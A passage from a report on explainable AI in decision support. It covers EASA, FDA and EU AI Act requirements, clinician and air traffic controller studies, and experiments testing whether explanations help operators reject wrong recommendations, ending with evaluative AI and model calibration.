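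Whether a tool needs operational explanations depends on what it does. EASA considers the existing rules on interface design sufficient for a display that only makes other aircraft easier to spot. Explanations become necessary once a tool supports a choice, for example by suggesting where to divert a flight.

Under objective EXP-10, a company seeking approval should first determine how much explanation each output relevant to the user's task needs. The objectives after EXP-10 correspond to five attributes.

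| Attribute | Objectives | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| Relevance | EXP-12 | Give users what they need to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| Level of abstraction | EXP-13, EXP-14 | Fit the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system, and let users adjust it where the system allows |
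| Timeliness | EXP-15, EXP-16 | Decide when explanations appear, and provide more detail on request |
| Validity | EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |

Users should also have training and procedures for when the system reports that conditions are outside the operating domain or that confidence is low (objective EXP-18). They should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (objective EXP-19).

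EASA suggests ways to meet EXP-11 to EXP-16 but none for EXP-17, which covers validity, although validity may be the hardest attribute to demonstrate. Hwang and colleagues found that running SHAP again on the same case can produce a different main reason.

For relevance, EASA lists what an explanation might contain:

- the goal of the decision or action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
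- the reasoning in this case, such as its steps or the weight of each factor
- the features of the situation that the system selected and analysed
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data.

The last item should be added to the list derived above. In EASA's example, two pilots assessing the weather need to know whether they are using the same source, because sources differ in their values and reliability. EASA's list, in turn, omits rejected alternatives, which the agency covers in a separate objective (HF-05). Under that objective, systems that collaborate with the user should describe alternative solutions by their effects on factors such as flight time, workload and distance.

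More detail takes longer to absorb. EASA warns that a long explanation is ineffective if the user can't take it in, and that a terse one may not be enough for them to understand the advice. The designer can set a default level of detail, the user can choose one in advance, or the system can adapt it to the situation within fixed limits.

Explanations can also be spread over time. Users can learn in training how the system generally behaves and use this knowledge later to interpret its actions, which EASA calls "latent explainability". Some information must still come before an action. For example, the crew must know before a system lowers an aircraft's landing gear, because this affects how the aircraft flies. Other explanations can wait until afterwards.

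Trust seems a risky criterion for deciding how much detail to show. EASA reasons that users who trust the system may accept less detail, while those with little trust may want more. If designers act on this, the users most inclined to follow wrong advice will see the least information that could warn them it is wrong.

None of this is binding yet. EASA (2026) has released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic). It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August 2026. The proposed rules are in a separate document, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities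 in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals, dating Proposed Issue 03 to 3 June 2026 and NPA 2025-07 to 10 November 2025.

### Independent review in US medical guidance

Independent review is the last of the FDA's four criteria for exempting software from regulation as a medical device. Software that fails this criterion is still lawful, but it remains a device. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It isn't binding, and makers may meet the criterion in other ways.

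Section IV(4) sets out what the software or its labelling should provide. Sorted by level, it looks like this:

| What the clinician should receive | Level |
|---|---|
| The intended use, users and patients | Model |
| The required inputs, how to obtain them, and how good the data must be | Model |
| A plain-language summary of the method or logic | Model |
| A description of the data behind the software | Model |
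| Results of clinical validation, including groups for which performance is untested or varies widely | Model |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values | Case |
| How the software applied its logic to this patient | Case |

Most of the rows are model-level, although the whole list serves a clinician deciding about one patient. The FDA wants clinicians to see the data description so they can judge whether the data represent their own patients. A doctor treating a pregnant woman has good reason to ask how many pregnant women the validation study included, and can find that number only in model-level information.

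In the case-level rows, the FDA doesn't require an attribution or a counterfactual. In its example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure, the output describes how the patient's data match the criteria in a clinical guideline and indicates whether any expected input was missing. In another example, software that counts the daily steps of patients with chronic lung disease points out days without data and large swings between days, since both could affect the analysis.

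Software that follows explicit rules can easily show how it matched a patient to a guideline. This is harder with a neural network, but the FDA expects adequate background information in plain language, however complex or proprietary the software is. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the facts most relevant to the decision first. Some developers may have to test their designs with users to check that they achieve this.

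### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical tools and credit scoring, to make them transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. Most of this information is about the model as a whole. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't require every provider to explain individual outputs.

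Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the system. The provider must enable this person, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The person must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article leaves open which facts about a case they must see in order to do this. (Some affected persons have a separate right to an explanation.)

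The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In aviation, the requirements take effect through the sector's own rules, so EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the part of the Act that contains both articles.

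### What clinicians asked for

For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The clinicians met in two groups for about 35 minutes and discussed example patients, but did not try out a tool.

The clinicians wanted facts more than recommendations. One doctor said they would trust a system that listed the factors in favour of discharge more than one that kept repeating that a patient could go to a ward. Another was uncomfortable with a system recommending any action, but thought an alert might prompt a second look at something missed. A nurse said staff can overlook previous visits and infection status when admitting a patient. The clinicians asked for a short summary with the option to click for more, which is close to EASA's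 objective EXP-16.

Medical staff also described information that a computer may lack. A blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but abnormal for some. Staff learn a lot by looking at a patient from the end of the bed, and whether they can discharge someone depends partly on free beds elsewhere. A list of alternatives can inform operators but also narrow their thinking. One doctor worried that a system offering three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth.

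In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven laboratory values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Each participant saw the same prediction explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and an anchor rule, with a brief introduction to each.

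Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, mostly because they could read it quickly. Ten ranked the rule last. It used only two laboratory values, and many participants said they learned nothing new from it. The SHAP chart still lacked normal ranges and changes in values over time, which participants wanted to see. One said a risk of 83% meant little unless they knew how far it had risen. Eight wanted to combine several types of explanation.

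These are stated preferences about one static example. Haas and colleagues didn't measure whether any explanation improved a decision. They built the underlying model from the records of 118 patients and consider it unfit for clinical use.

One result suggests the preferred explanation may also mislead. Nine participants responded positively about SHAP when asked what each explanation told them about the reliability or accuracy of the prediction. But a SHAP chart shows only how much each input contributed to the prediction, and it would look just as orderly if the prediction were wrong. Ten participants said the chart matched their own clinical reasoning, and some may have mistaken this agreement for accuracy.

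### Explanations that operators misread

In the same study, six participants thought the three rows of the counterfactual table showed one patient changing over time, when each row was a separate "what if" scenario. Others understood the table but feared that colleagues would act on it. The table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and one cardiologist warned that this could lead to an inappropriate transfusion.

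*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) reports more widespread confusion. Ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid looked at a tool that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return. They said aloud whatever they were thinking, a method that avoids leading questions. For a straightforward case, they first saw only the predicted risk of 61%. The researchers then explained the prediction by showing a few past patients who had strongly influenced it. A more complex case followed, with everything on one screen.

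Seven of the ten participants said that seeing past patients beside the score confused or misled them, and only three understood what the past patients were for. The tool had learned from over 1,000 patients, but some participants thought it had compared their patient with only the two or three on the screen. One objected to the comparison because a past patient had received a different type of surgery and treatment.

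Most participants weren't satisfied with the score alone either. They asked which characteristics mattered most, and several wanted to see how the risk would change under different treatments. The display also omitted the tool's accuracy, which was 68% on 200 patients the developers had kept out of training. An oncologist who knew about one prediction in three was wrong would probably have treated the 61% with more caution, whatever explanation came with it.

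The participants all worked in one department, most spoke in a second language, and each session lasted less than 20 minutes. The result also concerns only one design, so it doesn't show that similar cases always confuse doctors. A sentence explaining what the cases were for might have prevented some of the confusion. In the German study, a short explanation cleared up most questions about the SHAP chart.

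Still, Anjara and colleagues learned things from these sessions that they hadn't learned in months of planning with clinicians. For example, nobody had specified how the display should indicate the model's accuracy. Designers who only ask operators what they want, without showing them a prototype, may miss such needs.

### When air traffic controllers want reasons

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked whether air traffic controllers (ATCOs) want explanations. Eight licensed controllers from four countries took part in online sessions of two to three and a half hours. They imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict between two aircraft and proposes turning one and changing the altitude of the other. The researchers then went through 11 reasons for wanting an explanation.

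All eight controllers wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven wanted one when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted explanations to learn from the system, or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. They were less interested when the advice matched their own assessment. The two most common reasons involve accounting for a decision, which controllers usually do after they have acted.

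These are also stated preferences about an imaginary system. Fennedy and colleagues also review experiments with prototypes, in which explanations did poorly. In two of them, controllers preferred a display with no explanation. The MAHALO project varied how closely the advice matched a controller's own way of resolving conflicts and how much the display revealed about the solution. The match affected the controllers' responses, but the extra information had no overall effect. In another project, controllers criticised charts of the factors behind take-off delays, including SHAP and LIME charts, because the factors shown had little operational relevance.

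The experiments show more than interviews because they record reactions to a display. But operators can accept advice or like a display and still decide badly. Only controlled experiments that include wrong recommendations can show whether explanations help operators catch errors.

### A controller with seconds to act

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying towards each other at 480 knots each, closing the gap by 16 nautical miles a minute. They are 13 miles apart, and the controller has to keep them at least 5 miles apart. He has 30 seconds before they get too close, and the radio call and the pilot's response will use up much of that. A tool proposes that one aircraft turn right.

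EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and no benefit from one, so most of the list can be left off the screen. The controller still needs a warning if the tool's data are out of date or the situation is outside the tool's operating domain. He can read the warning in a second and know to use his own plan.

If the proposal matches what the operator was about to do, he needs nothing more. If it differs, it would probably help most to add one fact he may have missed, such as a third aircraft climbing nearby. None of the studies above tested such a display, but it resembles the alerts the clinicians in Bristol said they would welcome.

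In 30 seconds the controller can't independently review the basis of the proposal the way the FDA expects clinicians to. If he follows it against his own judgment, he is relying on the tool's general performance, which somebody must have tested beforehand. Designers can also give him more time. If the tool detects the same conflict five minutes before the aircraft come too close, when they are still 85 miles apart, he can compare alternatives. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the role planned for the human is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It would not be realistic to rely on this controller to catch the tool's mistakes within 30 seconds.

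### A mistyped input

The doctor has now ordered the lactate test for the second patient. The laboratory measures 4.2, but a nurse types 1.2. The software counts anything above 2 as raised, so it records his lactate as normal, puts his risk at 14% and doesn't recommend a call. With the correct value, it would put his risk at 29% and recommend a call.

Measured against the average patient in the hospital, the attributions are +0.84 for fast breathing, −0.18 for lactate, −0.28 for age and +0.10 for the absence of asthma. They are faithful to what the tool computed. They also look plausible, since a normal lactate result should lower the risk, and they show no sign of an error.

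The FDA recommends warnings about unexpected values, which would catch some typing errors. If the nurse had typed 42, a range check would have flagged it, but it would miss 1.2 because that is a healthy value. The history of the patient's results, which clinicians in Bristol and Germany wanted to see, would help more if it included an earlier reading. A fall from 4.0 to 1.2 within an hour would look suspicious, although successful treatment can also lower lactate. Information about the operating domain wouldn't help, because the mistyped data describe an ordinary patient.

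A counterfactual would at least show the doctor which inputs to check. Either raised lactate (a risk of 29%) or an age over 75 (25%) would reverse the recommendation on its own. She can compare both entries with the laboratory report and the patient's date of birth. The screen could prompt her to do this by showing the source and time of each value, for example "lactate 1.2, entered by hand at 06:10". None of the four interview and think-aloud studies included a false input, so we can't learn from them how many doctors would check. It would be more reliable for the software to read the result directly from the laboratory's system, so that nobody has to type it.

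## Whether case breakdowns help operators catch wrong recommendations

A breakdown of the mistyped lactate case looks sensible, but one that shows asthma lowering a patient's risk would alarm a lung specialist. How much breakdowns help operators catch errors depends on how often real errors resemble the asthma case, and on what operators do when they see such an error.

### The argument for showing breakdowns

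The argument for putting breakdowns on the operator's screen has four steps:

1. Operators read the breakdown.
2. A wrong recommendation tends to have a breakdown that looks wrong.
3. Operators recognise that it looks wrong.
4. They then override the recommendation.

To catch the wrong recommendation for the first hospital patient, the doctor has to read the attributions and notice the −0.90 for asthma. She has to know that asthma doesn't protect a patient who is breathing fast, and then call the intensive care team even though the screen shows 13%. If she misses any of these steps, she follows the wrong advice, as she would have without the breakdown. She could even be worse off with the breakdown if its tidy list makes her trust the estimate more than she should.

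### How an experiment can test the argument

Researchers can test all four steps at once by showing one group recommendations alone and another group the same recommendations with explanations. Both groups must see the same cases, and the researchers should assign people to groups at random. They must also know the right answer to every case and include a known share of wrong recommendations. A third group that decides without recommendations shows how well people do alone.

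The results need two scores: the share of correct recommendations that people follow and the share of wrong ones that they reject. Following a wrong recommendation is called overreliance, rejecting a correct one is called underreliance, and avoiding both is called appropriate reliance. Total accuracy combines the two scores, so it can rise while people get worse at rejecting wrong recommendations. In the following invented example, two groups each decide 100 cases, and the tool is wrong in 20 of them.

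| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed, out of 80 | 56 (70%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 64 | 70 |

People who saw explanations followed both correct and wrong recommendations ten percentage points more often than people who didn't. They were no better at telling the two apart, but their accuracy rose because most of the recommendations were correct. Someone who followed every recommendation without looking at the cases would have scored 80%. If the tool were right in only 40 of 100 cases, following it more often by the same amount would lower accuracy from 52% to 50%.

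Total accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In the example, explanations prevented eight needless rejections but led to two more missed errors. If a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection, the group with explanations did more harm despite its higher accuracy. That ratio is plausible on a hospital ward, where a missed error can mean that nobody calls for help.

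*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists 16 studies that reported accuracy and eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI. Readers cannot tell from either figure alone whether people caught the AI's errors. If there are only two possible answers, however, readers can combine both figures with the share of wrong recommendations to calculate how often people accepted correct recommendations and how often they rejected wrong ones.

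Experiments usually include more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real tool, because researchers would otherwise need far more participants. An operator who encounters one error in fifty cases has less reason to stay alert than a participant who encounters one in four, so rejection rates from experiments may not apply to real work.

### Experiments up to 2023

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reported experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model had the information they needed to break down a prediction.

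People who saw the small model's weights were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as a price far too high for a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was.

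Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations had improved decisions in earlier studies only when the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In those studies, people could improve by agreeing with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

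In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when shown alone and by 4.4 points when shown with explanations, which were heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

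The researchers had also deliberately biased some models, for example to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Participants' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw these models' predictions alone and by 9.1 points when they also saw heat maps, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. This is strong evidence against the argument, because the participants were trained clinicians and the explanations should have exposed what the biased models were relying on. However, the experiment used written cases, so it doesn't show what clinicians would do with a patient in front of them.

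### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a language model's advice, which was wrong in a quarter of cases according to three car experts. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Some saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, so they could tell whether the two agreed.

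| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All of these, with an explanation for each verdict | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The results follow the same pattern as the invented example. Averaged over both kinds of display, explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by the share of correct decisions, so by their measure explanations improved it, even though people became no better at rejecting wrong advice. Always following the advice would have produced 75% correct decisions,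 more than any of the four groups achieved.

When the photographs and specifications pointed to the same answer, showing the separate verdicts cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Agreement didn't indicate accuracy in this study, because the researchers had chosen listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. In real tools, conflict may well predict errors. Participants couldn't have discovered such a link here even if it had existed, because they never learned which of their answers were right.

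The rejection figures are less precise than the others because each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations. Even so, the results show no sign that explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight claims with the help of a language model that was wrong about half of them. They could use its verdict or ask for more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

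Participants declined 64% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 61% when they saw reasons for the verdict and 68% when they saw reasons for the uncertainty. They used between 71% and 76% of the correct verdicts. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on either rate. Declining was easier than in the car study because participants didn't have to give a different answer or do the extra research.

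All three groups could open the two documents behind each verdict. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. So the explanations partly replaced checking the evidence, but they didn't lead people to accept more wrong verdicts.

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) report results that look more favourable. They asked 179 people to decide four loan applications, two of which the AI had predicted correctly and two incorrectly. Participants decided each case first with the prediction alone, then again after seeing a LIME list, a rule or a counterfactual. They were told that the AI was either 63% or 96% accurate, although everyone saw the same predictions. Before seeing any explanation, they agreed with the AI in more than three of the four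 cases on average.

The main finding is that counterfactuals raised the average number of correct decisions out of four by 0.31, mostly among people who believed the AI was 63% accurate. But the published averages for that group can't be right. After the explanation, its members reportedly made 2.84 correct decisions and agreed with the AI 3.48 times. These figures imply that they followed an average of 2.16 correct predictions, when there were only two.

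The figures for LIME lists are at least possible. They imply that rejection of wrong predictions rose from 18% to 32% in the group told 63%, and from 24% to 33% in the group told 96%. This is the best result for explanations among the recent experiments. But no group decided a second time without an explanation, so a second look at the case may have been enough to cause the increase. Each participant also saw only two wrong predictions.

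Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong recommendations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, and lay participants on 76%. When written reasoning accompanied the answer, the two groups didn't differ significantly. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who received no AI suggestions were wrong less often than people who did.

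In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object to judging clinical tools by reliance and accuracy at all, arguing that these scores miss many ways clinicians make good use of AI. For example, a doctor might disagree with a risk estimate but order a lactate test because the screen showed the result was missing. A reliance score would record only the disagreement. This is a good reason to measure more than reliance, but a tool meant to help people catch errors still has to pass a test of whether it does so.

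### Which of the four steps fails

People often don't read explanations when reading takes effort. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) describes a study in which expert board-game players mostly ignored an AI assistant's explanations, as many of them had ignored its recommendations. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which people opened only 10% to 28% of the links to sources. In their own experiment, 64% of participants opened all the documents, which were on the same screen. Designers can therefore do a lot to get people to read supporting material. But failure to read can't be the whole problem, because participants who saw written explanations reported using them in about 60% of their decisions and still accepted as much wrong advice as the others.

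The second step is weaker. Warren and colleagues' language model wrote explanations that supported its verdict whether or not the verdict was correct. Some participants spotted errors in its logic, but other wrong recommendations come with no visible flaw, as with the mistyped lactate result.

Even if breakdowns look odd more often for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, an odd breakdown may be a poor reason to override. Suppose the breakdown looks odd for 30% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. Out of 80 correct and 20 wrong recommendations, eight correct ones and six wrong ones would have odd breakdowns. An operator who overrode all 14 would be right in 78 cases, compared with 80 if she had followed every recommendation. She would do better to treat an odd breakdown as a reason to examine the case more closely.

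Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that recognition fails too, even among clinicians. Mishra and colleagues suggest this is because people study the model's reasoning and pay less attention to the case, which also fits the apartment experiments. They also cite research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust. As an exception, they mention an experiment in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. A contradiction is easier to notice than a wrong weight because noticing it requires no knowledge of medicine or house prices.

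People do take the last step and override the model. Participants in the car study rejected its advice in 30.5% of cases, but the advice was correct in more than two thirds of those cases. They seem to have been willing to disagree with the model but bad at choosing when. Nobody had told them what a conflict between the verdicts meant, so those who noticed one had no particular reason to act on it.

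### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation helps people decide well only if it lets them verify the answer. In a maze, for example, checking whether an exit is reachable normally means searching for a route. If the AI draws its route, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Tracing a line takes less work than solving the maze, so the drawing helps even if it reveals nothing about how the AI found the route.

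Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 participants over five studies. They assumed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, which are laborious to solve alone, but made little difference in easy ones, where people could check the answer without help. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to use and when correct answers earned a larger reward. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise concludes from this line of research that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if checking becomes easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

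The trade-off fits into a short formula. Checking is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c

where q is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d is the probability that a check would expose the error, L is the harm this would avoid, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that one recommendation in five is wrong and that the doctor values an avoided error at two hours of her time. If a check exposes half of all errors, it is worth up to 0.2 × 0.5 × 120 = 12 minutes. If it exposes one error in twenty, it is worth little more than a minute. An explanation can help by raising d or lowering c. If a long list of attributions takes time to read and rarely exposes an error, skipping it is a reasonable choice.

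This account explains the results of most of the experiments. The explanations in the car study described how the model reached its verdict but contained no new facts about the car. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the model, but a clinician still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the model is right.

It also explains why sources sometimes do better. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less likely to accept a language model's wrong answers if the answers listed sources. But people clicked on the sources only 22% to 28% of the time, and the researchers had chosen reliable ones, so the names of the sources may have helped more than their content. Every group in Warren and colleagues' own study had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance.

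In many decision support systems, operators can't check a recommendation directly, as they could by tracing a route. A doctor can't check a predicted risk before the outcome is known, but she can check the inputs, and a screen that shows the source of each one makes this easy. She would then catch the typing error, but to catch the asthma weight she would need the outcomes of similar past patients.

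### Evidence for and against the operator's own ideas

Miller thinks much of the trouble comes from giving a recommendation at all. He imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed an audience of more than 100 people, three preferred Bluster. He argues that decision support tools work like Bluster and should instead work like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support.

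Miller's argument starts from how experts decide. They use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence that supports or refutes each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best performers quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. A recommendation disrupts this process because it draws attention to one option, and the explanation then supplies reasons for it. The operator also has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and why the software made its recommendation, whereas evaluative AI is meant to leave only the question about the patient.

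Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

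Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate the evidence with a formula called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = ln [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is a hypothesis and x is a finding. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, and lactate is raised in 60% of patients with sepsis and 15% of those without it. A raised result has a weight of ln(0.60 / 0.15) = +1.39. If 10% of comparable patients have sepsis, the log-odds before the test are −2.20. Adding the weight gives log-odds of −0.81, or a probability of 31%. A finding that is equally common with and without sepsis has a weight of zero.

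When only two outcomes are possible, evidence for one counts equally against the other. For the hospital tool, a list of evidence for and against deterioration would therefore look much like the list of attributions without the recommendation. Miller's proposal should add more when there are several real options, as in diagnosing a patient or choosing a diversion airport.

### Tests of Miller's proposal and objections to it

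Le and colleagues asked 302 online participants to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices but no prediction.

| What participants saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct prediction |
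|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Its evidence only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Overreliance was about 20 points lower without the prediction, but it fell almost as much in the group that saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction, so hiding the prediction seems to account for the drop. People who saw the evidence on all three prices also lost less of the benefit of correct predictions. They agreed with correct predictions 22 points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points in the group that saw the prediction. Mishra and colleagues didn't find this improvement in telling good advice from bad.

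Le and colleagues had no group that judged the houses without any AI. People who know something about houses will agree with correct predictions more often than with wrong ones even without seeing the model's evidence, so some of the 22 points probably reflect their own knowledge. The gain in decision quality was also modest. The average Brier score (the squared error of people's stated confidence, where lower is better) was 0.27 with evidence on all prices and 0.29 with the prediction. Participants took about 18 minutes in each group, so the extra evidence didn't slow them down.

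A second test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement in decisions when a system offered evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. Participants made little use of the evidence, which appeared only if they asked for it. This may explain why the result differed from that of the house price study, and it agrees with the finding that people open documents more readily when they are already on the screen.

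Miller anticipated this problem. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence as well, and that his approach probably demands more mental effort, which people may dislike. He reports on experiments with "cognitive forcing", a milder remedy that makes people think before they see a recommendation, for instance by having them decide first. It slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked it least. He recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions when the decision-maker has time to explore the options. It wouldn't suit, for example, an air traffic controller who has 30 seconds to separate two aircraft.

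The evidence can also be wrong. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, the evidence clearly favoured a medium price and counted against a high one. Every participant who saw it chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and leave it as an open problem. The problem would also affect the hospital tool, because its evidence would come from the same model and data as the recommendation, including any mistyped input.

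## What designers learn from evaluating and describing the whole model

In most of the experiments, operators were poor at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. They saw one case at a time and could not look up how it turned out. Designers can evaluate the model on thousands of past cases with known outcomes and examine how each input generally affects its recommendations. A designer who does only one of these can miss a serious fault.

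### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to people who will have the outcome than to people who won't. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes the AUROC as the probability that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

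Suppose the hospital tool predicts risks of 29% and 13% for two patients who later deteriorate, and 23%, 9% and 5% for three who don't. Pairing each patient who deteriorates with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The tool ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a software error halved every predicted risk, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the highest risk would be 14.5% and the tool would recommend no calls for these patients.

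Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal that error. To measure it, designers sort the cases into bands by predicted risk and compare each band's average prediction with what happened:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b, N is the total number of cases, p_b is the band's average predicted risk, and o_b is the share of its cases that had the outcome. Good calibration isn't sufficient either, because a model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would have no calibration error but would not help a doctor decide whom to see first.

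### A calibration error that cancels out

Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients had predicted risks between 10% and 20%, with an average of 15%. Of these patients, 150 deteriorated, so the calibration error for the band is zero. The designer then separates the patients with asthma from the others.

| Patients | Number | Average predicted risk | Deteriorated | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
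| With asthma | 100 | 12% | 30 | 30% |
| Without asthma | 900 | 15.3% | 120 | 13.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 15% |

The tool underestimates the risk of patients with asthma by 18 percentage points and overestimates the risk of other patients by 2 points. Other patients outnumber those with asthma nine to one, so the two errors cancel exactly in the total. If the designer treats the two groups as separate bands, the calibration error is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 points.

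Chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 100 runs from about 22% to 40%. But someone who checks dozens of small groups will find a few alarming differences by chance.

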